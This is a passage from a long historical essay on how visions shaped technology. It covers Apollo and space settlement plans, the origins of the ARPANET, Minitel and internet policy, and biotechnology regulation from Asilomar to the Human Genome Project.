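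Kennedy was arguing about NASA's budget at that meeting, which gave him a reason to sound hard-headed. The journalist Hugh Sidey, who sat with him in the Cabinet Room two days after Gagarin's flight, describes in *Why We Went to the Moon* a man drawn to the history and poetry of the undertaking. The historian Roger Launius has also called Logsdon's picture of a deliberate, logical choice too "neat and tidy". But in 1963 Kennedy publicly proposed making the trip jointly with the Soviet Union, which fits a president who cared about cost and relations with Moscow better than one in love with the idea of a race.

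Eisenhower and Kennedy had the same engineers and the same long-range plan, and Kennedy's own advisers had warned him about the human spaceflight programme in January 1961. The political situation changed that spring, so the vision cannot explain the timing or the money. It does help to explain why Kennedy chose the Moon. Enthusiasts at NASA and in the Army had already studied how to get there, and von Braun's team was developing the Saturn rockets, so Johnson could offer a feasible project within weeks of Kennedy's request. If nobody had prepared one, Kennedy might well have chosen some other contest.

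The belief that there was a race to the Moon helped to create one. In 1961, American intelligence analysts assumed that the Soviet Union was aiming for the Moon but had no hard evidence. The Soviet government approved a landing programme only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech.

### What the public thought

Apollo was less popular at the time than many people remember. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think it was worth its cost, except in a poll taken at the time of the first landing, in July 1969, when 53% did. Between 45% and 60% said during the decade that the government was spending too much on space. A majority favoured paying for trips to the Moon in only one of the polls he collected from those years, taken in October 1965.

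Fear of the Soviet Union did not make the race to the Moon a priority for most Americans either. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and politics, reports that in 1964 only 26% wanted to "go all out" to beat the Russians there. In 1965, when people were asked for their top three priorities for the government, 4% included getting there first. Success did not create majority support for going further. When Gallup asked within days of the landing whether the country should set aside money for a flight to Mars, 53% said no.

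Most of these questions mentioned the cost, which affects the answers. In a 2019 poll that did not mention cost, 71% of Americans favoured sending astronauts back to the Moon. When the same pollsters asked about spending an extra $1.6 billion on this, only 45% called it a good use of money. The polls of the 1960s therefore do not show that people disliked the vision. Launius found that Americans have long thought well of NASA but ranked spaceflight below schools, pollution and poverty whenever they had to choose.

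Two groups held the vision. A large part of the public enjoyed it and came to think it feasible, but would not have paid for it. The other group was a few thousand engineers, officials and writers, some of whom drafted NASA's plans and could get a letter to the vice president. The public's goodwill probably made Apollo easier to defend in Congress, but the public did not demand the programme, and its doubts did not stop it. The engineers, officials and writers could not start the programme themselves, but they were ready when a president with other aims needed one.

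### Von Braun's sequence

In 1994 the space historian Dwayne Day used the term "von Braun paradigm" for a plan that NASA kept returning to: build a reusable shuttle, use it to build and supply a space station, go to the Moon, and then go to Mars. Apollo had skipped the first two steps because a single throwaway rocket could meet Kennedy's deadline. Von Braun did not mind. Neufeld shows that he had thought about flying straight to the Moon since the 1930s and never treated the order as fixed, though his articles and the Disney programmes led other people to see it that way.

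Thomas Paine, who ran NASA in 1969, remembered the *Collier's* and Disney pictures fondly. He had von Braun present a plan to a group advising President Nixon on what should follow Apollo. Under the plan, the first crew would leave for Mars in November 1981. Nixon would not pay for it, and NASA saved only the shuttle, which its planners had conceived largely as a way to carry crews and cargo to a space station. The shuttle first flew in 1981, but assembly of the International Space Station began only in 1998, so for its first 17 years the shuttle had no American station to supply.

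President George H. W. Bush proposed the remaining steps in 1989. In 90 days, NASA's planners drew up plans for a lunar base and a permanent foothold on Mars that would cost several hundred billion dollars, and the proposal collapsed. In 2004 President George W. Bush again made the Moon and Mars the goals, but decided to retire the shuttle once the station was finished. Two crews had died in shuttle accidents. *Origins of 21st-Century Space Travel* (Asner and Garber, 2019) traces his plan to studies NASA had supported since 1999, which were ready when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003 and forced a decision. President Obama cancelled the resulting Moon programme in 2010.

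The sequence may owe less to von Braun than its name implies. European writers had imagined winged spacecraft before him. In 1962 a space probe confirmed that Venus was far too hot for people, which left the Moon and Mars as the only obvious worlds to land on. By 1989 hardly anyone at NASA mentioned von Braun, and the man who wrote Bush's speech told McCurdy that the real missions of the 1960s had inspired him.

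The space station is the best evidence that the vision had some influence of its own. Von Braun wanted large crews in orbit partly to watch the Earth and to keep the equipment working. *The Space Shuttle Decision* explains that by the early 1960s, long-lasting electronics and radio links let small automatic satellites do much of this work. NASA still went on asking for a big station for two more decades. Part of the reason was that its centres and contractors wanted the work, but the vision determined which programme they asked for. It had much less influence on how much money presidents and Congress gave them.

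### O'Neill's settlements and the Moon Agreement

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, thought planets were the wrong place to settle. In 1974 he proposed huge rotating cylinders in open space. Their spin would imitate gravity, and mirrors would bring in sunlight. Builders would use material from the Moon, because launching a tonne from there takes about a twentieth as much energy as launching it from Earth. The settlers would earn their living by building satellites that collected solar power and beamed it to Earth.

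Gerard O'Neill's admirers founded the L5 Society in 1975, naming it after a point in the Moon's orbit where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon would hold a space settlement in place. Its main campaign was against the Moon Agreement, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1979. The treaty calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to setting up an international regime to govern mining once mining becomes feasible. The society feared that no company would invest under such terms, which would have left the settlements without building material. It hired a Washington lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, and its members wrote to and telephoned senators. American diplomats had helped to negotiate the text, but the United States never signed it.

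Members remembered this as their victory, and the timing supports them, since the administration's interest faded as the campaign went on. But the Soviet Union and China did not sign either, although the L5 Society did not lobby there. Fewer than 20 countries have joined, and none had sent people into space on its own rockets. American mining companies were already fighting the same "common heritage" principle in negotiations over the deep seabed. The campaign probably made the refusal quicker and more certain, but the United States would quite likely have stayed out anyway.

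Blocking a treaty was also easier than winning money. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so a minority of worried senators can block it, while a space settlement needs large budgets every year for decades. According to a history that Bainbridge cites, the American groups that campaigned for space between 1972 and 1984 achieved no significant breakthroughs. O'Neill sat on a national commission that discussed space settlements in its 1986 report, but Washington quickly dismissed the report.

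### Founders who pay for their own visions

O'Neill's most important convert may have been Jeff Bezos, a Princeton student in the 1980s. Bezos founded Amazon and then, in 2000, the rocket company Blue Origin. In 2017 he said he was selling about a billion dollars of Amazon shares a year to pay for Blue Origin. In 2019 he showed an audience pictures of settlements like O'Neill's and said that heavy industry should move off the Earth. Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with money from the sale of PayPal, aiming to make humanity a "multi-planetary species" by settling Mars.

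A founder with this much money does not have to win over voters who would rather fund schools, and so largely avoids the obstacle that stopped Paine in 1969. But this independence is only partial. The New Atlantis notes that Musk has admitted SpaceX would not exist without NASA's business, and that most private work in space is launching and servicing satellites.

It is hard to tell how much the founders' visions have changed the rockets. SpaceX's largest rocket, Starship, burns methane, which settlers could make on Mars from carbon dioxide and water ice. But methane also leaves less soot in an engine than kerosene does, which makes the engine easier to reuse. Blue Origin and the Chinese company LandSpace chose methane too, though neither was planning a city on Mars. The vision may have had more influence on reuse, which Musk pursued through years of failed landings when established rocket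 companies saw too little demand to justify the expense.

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023, in a deal that valued the two together at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). The stated reason was to put data centres into orbit, where satellites could run AI on solar power as demand for electricity grew (AFP, *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers*, 2026). SpaceX also presented the purchase as part of its mission to expand humanity's presence beyond Earth (Space Coast Daily, *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Build and Launch Space-Based Massive Solar-Powered Orbital Data*, 2026).

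The deal also had a financial reason. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it paid for xAI with its own shares. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, points out that this gave xAI's investors a way to turn their holdings into cash. AFP noted that funding for the AI industry's building boom was showing early signs of tension. *xAI Blasts Off* adds that outsiders could hardly judge the deal's finances, because both companies were private.

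Plans for data centres in orbit would explain a contract between the two companies better than a merger, since SpaceX launches satellites for many customers it does not own. Musk had begun to promote the idea only in the months before the deal, while his plans for Mars are as old as SpaceX. He controlled both companies, so the purchase could go ahead even if nobody else believed in computing in orbit. In the coming share sale, however, he would be asking outside investors to pay for that future in advance.

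## Computer networks and the internet since 1960

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who pictured people and computers thinking together, spent two years distributing the Pentagon's money for computer research. Von Braun had needed a president to pay for his vision, whereas Licklider's case shows what happens when the person with the vision also controls the budget.

### People and computers as partners

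In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept track of how he spent the hours he regarded as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into comparable units. Once he had a graph, he usually saw the answer at once. Computers were little help, because most took jobs in batches and a scientist might wait days for a result.

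Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, while a computer did the routine work as they went along. A large computer was too expensive for one person, so many would have to use it at once through time-sharing, in which the machine switches between users so fast that each seems to have it alone. Licklider expected time-shared "thinking centers" within 10 or 15 years and pictured a network connecting them.

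Licklider was also arguing with people who wanted full automation. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, but cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. He figured this left five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

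In *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, the historian Chigusa Kita (2003) traces the idea to an unpublished 1957 paper in which Licklider reworked SAGE, the Air Force's network of air-defence computers, into a network for scientists.

### Two years with a budget

In 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted better systems for commanding its forces and gave the problem to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had set up after Sputnik. Licklider took charge of ARPA's new computing office on 1 October 1962. *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office* puts his initial budget at $10 million a year. By 1965 the office had $15 million, far more than other agencies spent on computing research, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The office did not send proposals to outside reviewers, so a manager with an idea had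 to convince only the head of the office and the director of ARPA, who in Licklider's time was busy with missile defence.

Licklider used the money to pursue his vision. Kita found that eight of the first nine groups he funded worked on time-sharing, although the study ARPA had commissioned on computers in military command never mentioned it. The largest project, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began in 1963 and had received $25 million by 1970. When Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the mouse, asked for a small computer of his own, Licklider told him to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of kilometres away. Engelbart recalled that the first year was very unproductive.

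These choices pass the records test better than anything in the history of reactors or rockets, because the military's advisers had not asked for time-sharing and at least one grantee wanted something else. But they do not show that time-sharing depended on Licklider, since MIT already had a working system in 1961 and most computer manufacturers had announced their own by 1965.

Licklider described a computer network in his *Memorandum For Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network* (April 1963), a rambling note about a postponed meeting, addressed to the groups he funded. He imagined himself in Santa Monica, analysing data from a hearing experiment. He would find the graph-plotting program he needed on a disc in Berkeley and use it without caring which computer did the work. For that, the centres would have to agree on conventions, since each had its own programming languages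 and habits. The network he had in mind included at least four large computers and perhaps six or eight small ones.

He later called the name "intentionally grandiloquent", according to History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network*, and said getting time-sharing to work was all his office could manage. He left in 1964 without having funded a network.

### How the ARPANET got built

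Each director of the office could choose his successor, which the National Research Council credits with keeping the vision coherent. But Licklider's immediate successor, Ivan Sutherland, cared more about graphics and expected that in the distant future machines working alone would replace the partnership between people and computers. Robert Taylor, who took over in 1966, had come to share Licklider's vision. He used three computers, each through its own terminal in his office, and he wanted the groups around each machine to be able to work with the others.

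In February 1966 Taylor asked ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, for money. Taylor remembered the conversation lasting about 15 minutes, and History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET* reports that he got roughly $1 million, which Herzfeld took from another project. In the interview *Charles Herzfeld*, Herzfeld objected that this version made the idea sound new to him. The Internet Hall of Fame describes him discussing a network with Licklider years earlier, when Licklider thought it was too soon. The quick decision is therefore evidence of the vision's influence, since Licklider had already persuaded Herzfeld.

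The researchers were harder to win over. Taylor wanted Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run the project, but Roberts kept refusing. ARPA paid for about half of the laboratory's work, so Taylor had Herzfeld telephone its director, and about a month later Roberts accepted. Most of the groups that were to join the network did not want to share their computers. Even Licklider, by then running the MIT project, met resistance from his staff, who had heard more about the intergalactic network than anyone else but resisted once it was going to take up their time and computing power. ARPA could press the groups because it was paying for their research.

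Licklider had pictured large computing centres, but Roberts's network had no centre. Each site got a small computer that cut messages into short blocks, called packets, and passed them along leased telephone lines. Several of its ideas came from people with other aims. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation had designed a network in the early 1960s that could survive an enemy attack, and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory wanted quick responses for people using distant computers. ARPA invited bids in July 1968, received twelve and chose Licklider's former employer, Bolt Beranek and Newman, which started work in January 1969. The ARPANET had four sites in 1970 and 23 a year later.

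Kita concludes that neither the thinking centres nor the memo directly set the office's agenda for networking. Roberts, however, recalled that conversations with Licklider at a conference in November 1964 had convinced him that connecting computers was the next thing to work on, though he still had to be pushed into the job two years later. The official case for the network was that it would save money. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *A History of the ARPANET* (1981) records an ARPA estimate that duplicated work more than doubled national spending on creating and maintaining software.

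Unlike Licklider, Baran and Davies did not get a national network, though both had good designs. The telephone company AT&T opposed Baran's plan, and in 1965 he advised the Air Force to shelve it when the job was about to go to an agency he thought would botch it. Davies got a network only within his own laboratory. Without Licklider, someone would surely still have connected computers across the United States in the 1970s, but it might well have been a telephone company. His vision and budget together brought the network about sooner and put researchers in charge of it, though it still took ten years. Licklider said in the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016) that he had not known how much longer it takes to build a system than to share a vision of it.

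Some scholars also credit the researchers' values with the internet's openness. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly reports Patrice Flichy's argument that free access and cooperation among equals came from how computer scientists imagined their own community. The ARPANET's rules for exchanging data did come from an informal group of researchers, many of them students. But because the Pentagon paid for the lines, the researchers had no customers to bill, and they had no authority over one another's computers, so they could hardly have run the network any other way.

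### The Soviet network

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began to plan a computer network, later known as OGAS, to run the Soviet economy. A centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 regional centres, and these to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would see what each factory had made and needed, and Glushkov hoped that electronic accounts would one day replace cash. He put the cost at 20 billion roubles over 15 years and told the government that the work would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

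The historian Benjamin Peters explains in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) why so little came of this. The Soviet Union had capable mathematicians, and its armed forces already ran computer networks for air defence. In 1959 an army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, had proposed that civilian planners use military computers at night, and he lost his post for it. Glushkov had better connections, but OGAS would have let whoever ran it see into every ministry's affairs, and the Ministry of Finance and the Central Statistical Administration both wanted to control it. When the Politburo considered the plan on 1 October 1970, the two most powerful men in the country, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were absent, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for a smaller project. The Politburo let each ministry build its own computer centres, most of which never worked together.

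Peters finds it ironic that American researchers cooperated on state subsidies while Soviet institutions competed like unregulated businesses. The account of the Politburo meeting rests largely on the recollections of Glushkov, who had reason to blame a rival. OGAS might have failed even if the Politburo had approved it, because Soviet computers were scarce and often incompatible, and nobody has since managed to run a whole economy with such a system.

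Taylor asked one official for a million dollars, and his network threatened nobody outside a few laboratories. Glushkov's vision matched the state's ideology, which should have helped him, but he needed the consent of the ministries that stood to lose from it.

### Minitel

France built a network that ordinary people used. In 1978 two senior officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, told President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing that merging computers with telecommunications would transform society, and that France had to master the change or depend on the American company IBM. Their report became a bestseller. The state telephone administration then began to lend subscribers the Minitel, a small screen and keyboard on which they could look up telephone numbers instead of in a printed directory.

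The administration had been working on such systems before the report came out. It had also nearly finished a huge expansion of the telephone network, and its suppliers needed new orders. The vision probably did not start the project, but it made the project easier to defend.

From 1984, Minitel users could also reach private services and pay for them by the minute on their telephone bills. The telephone administration passed most of the money on to the companies that ran the services. People booked trains, checked their bank accounts and paid for erotic chat. In the late 1990s there were about 9 million terminals and some 25 million users. Britain had opened a similar service, Prestel, in 1979, but its users had to get their own equipment, and it never reached 100,000 subscribers. Since the technology was much the same, France's free terminals and simple billing explain the difference better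 than French enthusiasm for the future.

Minitel's success then slowed France's move to the internet. Households that could already bank and shop by Minitel had less reason to buy a computer, and in 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that the system could become a brake on newer technology. Minitel closed in 2012. The administration had also favoured its own kind of network over Cyclades, a French research project whose design influenced the internet, and the government had stopped funding Cyclades around the end of the 1970s. In *Minitel* (2017), Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll reject the usual conclusion that states stifle innovation, because the public platform supported thousands of private businesses. Minitel lost to the internet, which anyone could extend without a telephone company's permission and much of which the American government had paid for.

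### From communes to cyberspace

In the 1960s many young Americans saw computers as instruments of bureaucracy and war. By the 1990s many people, some of them from the same generation, saw them as tools of personal freedom. Fred Turner, a media historian, explains the change in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) through the career of Stewart Brand. In 1968 Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which recommended tools and books to people leaving for rural communes. Turner calls these people New Communalists. They distrusted politics and hoped to change society by changing minds and sharing tools. Also in 1968, Brand helped film Engelbart's public demonstration of his ARPA-funded system. In 1985 he co-founded the WELL, an early online community near San Francisco. Several of its members later wrote for *Wired*, a magazine that began spreading their view of the internet in 1993.

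Turner shows how this circle made computing look like a continuation of the counterculture and then made allies on the right. In 1994 a think tank with ties to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich and funding from telecommunications companies called for government to withdraw from cyberspace in its "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". *Wired* put Gingrich on its cover the next year.

John Perry Barlow, a former cattle rancher and lyricist for the Grateful Dead, wrote the best-known statement of the vision. On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which banned making "indecent" material available to minors online. Barlow responded that day from the World Economic Forum in Davos with "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". He told governments that they had no sovereignty over the internet and could not enforce their rules there, and that its users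 would settle their own conflicts.

### The American rules of 1996 and 1997

The Act that Barlow denounced also contained Section 230, the law most often credited with the freedom of American internet companies. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects services that remove material they find objectionable. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company that moderated its site faced more legal risk than one that did nothing. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the provision, online companies supported it, and the House passed it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995.

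Barlow's declaration came too late to affect any of this, but the law reflects the same vision. Cox and Wyden wrote into it that the internet had flourished with minimal regulation and that its market should stay "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Such preambles often have little practical effect, but judges used this one. When Kenneth Zeran sued America Online in the late 1990s for leaving up malicious postings after he had complained, a federal appeals court relied partly on Congress's stated purpose in ruling that even a warning did not make the company liable. The European Union's rules of 2000 protected hosts only if they acted once they knew of illegal material. Europe also had fewer internet companies to lobby for stronger protection, so it is unclear how much of the difference the vision explains.

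In July 1997 the Clinton administration issued its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, coordinated by White House adviser Ira Magaziner. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The administration asked governments to avoid new taxes and tariffs on online trade and to leave privacy mostly to industry codes. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and the United States began to hand management of internet addresses to a private non-profit body, ICANN.

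Much of this privately run network already existed, for older reasons. In 1980 the telephone regulator left computer services that ran over telephone lines unregulated, and in 1983 it exempted them from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. The government broke up AT&T in 1984. The National Science Foundation, which had built the internet's main American backbone for universities, handed the traffic over to commercial carriers in 1995. The officials behind the earlier decisions were thinking about telephone monopolies, and they acted before Barlow wrote about cyberspace. Telephone and cable companies lobbied over the 1996 Act chiefly to get into one another's markets.

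The vision is easiest to separate from the lobbying where the two conflicted, as they did over copyright. Barlow had argued in *Wired* in 1994 that copyright could not survive online, but film and music companies wanted it strengthened. The government abandoned the vision in favor of this powerful industry. The *Framework* endorsed stronger copyright, and in 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. The government also hesitated to follow the vision even when business agreed with it. Both Barlow's friends and the software industry opposed limits on exporting strong encryption, but the administration did not relax them until 2000.

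Free speech was the exception. Congress easily passed the ban on indecent material, but the Supreme Court struck it down in June 1997 after a challenge by civil liberties groups, librarians and companies. The justices reasoned that the internet deserved more protection than broadcasting because it let almost anyone become a speaker. Barlow's circle had been making a similar argument for years. Here the vision probably changed the law, because it gave the judges a picture of a technology few of them had used.

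### What the vision left out

Barlow and his allies thought mainly about government power. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron objected in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology" that public money had built the network the libertarians were celebrating and that many poorer Americans were not on it. In 1997 the political theorist Langdon Winner added that the enthusiasts confused the freedom of individuals with the freedom of very large companies. Few of the enthusiasts expected that people would gather on a handful of sites because everyone else was there, or that those sites would make their money by recording what their users did.

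When asked in 2004 about his earlier optimism, Barlow said that "we all get older and smarter", but in 2016 he still maintained that cyberspace was naturally immune to sovereignty. Wyden has continued to defend Section 230 while complaining that companies benefited from its protection from lawsuits and neglected the moderation it was meant to encourage. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web and gave it away, said in 2018 that the web had failed humanity instead of serving it.

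## Biotechnology since 1973

Unlike most of the people who built the internet, the first genetic engineers worried early on about the harm their work might do, and in 1974 they stopped some of their own experiments.

In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy it, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, also at Stanford, had already put off an experiment with a virus that causes tumours in rodents. He later explained in *Nature* that several scientists had feared that bacteria carrying the viral DNA might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest work until a conference could discuss it. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone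 complied.

### What the scientists decided at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. The lawyer Harold Green writes in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five non-scientists invited to take part.

The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and filtered the exhaust air. The most important safeguard was to be bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Copying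 random pieces of monkey DNA required the third level and weakened bacteria, because the pieces might contain a virus that could infect people. Copying frog DNA required only the second level. Some experiments had to wait, including any that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

Nobody had data to support these gradings. Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, heckled that the participants could not even measure the risks. In Cobb's view, the participants accepted rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

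In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned the recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. No accident had prompted the guidelines, but people had already imagined an escaped germ.

### The questions they left out

The summary statement has one sentence on the "serious problems" that might arise later from large-scale use in industry, medicine and farming. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity, meaning protection against deliberate misuse. The participants also did not discuss who would own the technology. Stanford and the University of California had already applied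 for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, and Cobb reports that Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting. If the news had come out, the scientists' restraint would have looked like an attempt to get rich.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The same year, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer objected that nobody had explicitly considered the work's social and ethical implications, including the possible engineering of human beings (reproduced in Inf'OGM, 2025).

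Hurlbut, a historian of science, thinks the meeting's lasting effect was a way of dividing authority between scientists and the public. Scientists announce that something new has arrived and list the dangers they know how to assess, and the public then joins a discussion whose terms the scientists have already set. Under this arrangement, questions about who will own the seeds, or whether anyone should alter an embryo, seem irrelevant. In a chapter of Jasanoff and Kim's *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, he describes this as a sociotechnical imaginary in which science produces novelty and society can only react. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the approach protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually leads to distrust. Scientists also cite the 1975 meeting as a precedent, as they did in 2015 when they began to discuss editing human embryos.

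Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped to organise the meeting, reply that they left ethics out deliberately because they had too little time and the applications were too speculative to discuss. They also point to the results. By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, Congress had passed no restrictive law, and the rules had loosened as the fears faded. Other biologists thought even this much caution had been a mistake. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes an interview in which Berg did not want to say whether he regretted raising the alarm.

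The safety record is good evidence that the scientists were not reckless, but Hurlbut's complaint is about who chose the questions. The defence against that complaint is strong for human genetic engineering, because no baby was born from an edited embryo until 2018. It is weak for commerce, because the patent application already existed, researchers from Merck and General Electric attended the meeting, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the next year.

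An episode in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives some support to both sides. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents to study it. After months of hearings, the board let the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. Ordinary people could evidently judge the science, and they largely agreed with the scientists. But the council had asked them whether the laboratories were safe for the neighbourhood, the same question the scientists had asked at Asilomar.

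### Similar science, different rules

American, British and German biologists used much the same methods, but their governments regulated them differently. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff argues that each country saw something different as new. American officials saw new products, which existing agencies could check like any others. British officials saw a new process that needed its own expert committees, the first of which included some trade union and public members. Germans argued about a programme, an alliance of state, science and industry, and many distrusted such alliances because of what doctors and scientists had done under the Nazis.

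The differences had practical effects. American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982. In Germany, the chemical company Hoechst built a plant near Frankfurt to make insulin in a similar way, but in November 1989 a court in Hesse stopped it from operating because no law expressly permitted such plants. The finished plant stood idle, as the Zwentendorf reactor in Austria had. Parliament passed a law the next year, but Hoechst did not begin regular production until 1998. Commercial interests can't easily explain the delay, since Hoechst was one of the country's largest companies and had already paid for the plant.

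Embryo research divided the three countries again. In 1990 Britain allowed it for the first 14 days of an embryo's development, and Germany made it a crime. The United States later refused it federal money but left private laboratories largely alone. Jasanoff and colleagues describe the German debate over stem cells as a conflict between competing visions of what Germany could be and what it had been.

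Genetically modified (GM) crops produced the widest split between America and Europe. The European Community adopted a special approval procedure for GM organisms in 1990, before any company was selling such crops in Europe or America, so the difference in approach predated the dispute. In 1992 American food regulators decided that most GM foods needed no special approval. American farmers began to plant the crops widely in 1996. That March, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. From late 1998 until 2004 the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. More than 90% of American maize and soya is now GM, while European farmers grow only one GM maize, most of it in Spain.

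The industry tried to win Europeans over with a better vision. *Shifting tenses* (Brown, 2006) describes a 1997 report in which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller advised European biotechnology companies to stop arguing about health and the environment, which it called "communications killing fields", and to offer symbols of hope and caring instead. Someone leaked the report to Greenpeace, which published it. Within a year or so the American company Monsanto had adopted the slogan "Food, Health and Hope", and the freeze on approvals began at about the same time. Most of the first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects, so shoppers saw little benefit for themselves.

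Self-interest also explains part of the European position. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients cheaply, and European farmers had less to gain from American seeds. The EU still imports large quantities of GM soya for animal feed because it grows little soya of its own. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the stricter rules, so the European vision may be changing too.

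### What the genome was going to do

Berg and Singer concede that scientists at the time of Asilomar expected important products sooner than they arrived. The same happened on a larger scale with the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion.

In June 2000, when the first draft of the human genome was ready, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". In the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2001, Francis Collins, who led the publicly funded American effort, and Victor McKusick made predictions specific enough to check. They expected doctors to have predictive genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010. By 2020, they expected new gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental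 illness, and the most progress in treating cancer.

The prediction for 2010 largely failed. That year, Nina Paynter and colleagues reported on a study that followed more than 19,000 American women for about 12 years. A score based on 101 genetic variants did not improve predictions of heart disease after accounting for ordinary risk factors, though asking about family history did. Most common diseases turned out to involve hundreds or thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. If 10 in 100 people get a disease and a variant raises the risk by 15%, 11.5 in 100 carriers will get it, and a doctor would give them the same advice as everyone else. Collins himself wrote in 2010 that the effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest.

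His predictions for 2020 were more accurate, at least for cancer, where doctors now often choose drugs based on a tumour's mutations. But the most important new drugs for diabetes, semaglutide and its relatives, came from research on gut hormones that began in the 1980s, and most people with high blood pressure or depression still took types of drug that existed in 2000.

Other promises had mixed results too. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) reports that many Icelanders bought shares in deCODE, a company set up to study their genes, and that the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value. In 2003 the British government suggested that regulators might license gene therapies within five to ten years, although two patients in a French trial had recently developed leukaemia. Europe licensed its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012. It reached one paying patient before its maker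 let the licence lapse in 2017. Gene therapy has since partly recovered, much as the hype cycle would predict.

The promises still attracted money. In *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* (2016), Michael Joyner, Nigel Paneth and John Ioannidis estimated that about $15 billion of the roughly $26 billion the NIH gave to outside researchers went to projects linked to the terms "gene", "genome", "stem cells" or "regenerative medicine". They argued that the idea behind this spending, that ever deeper knowledge of genes and cells would transform health, had largely failed, and they wanted funders to judge it by its effects on people's health. The figure probably overstates the idea's influence, because biologists study genes for many reasons and a search for "gene" will include most of that research.

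Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin had made a related argument in *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004). They compared companies' research spending with results such as patents and new medicines, and found that the results had not kept pace. They argued that biotechnology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as most technologies do, so governments that planned for a revolution were planning for the wrong thing. Biotechnology could still matter a great deal in the end, as slow technologies can, and the paper's evidence stops just after the genome project finished.

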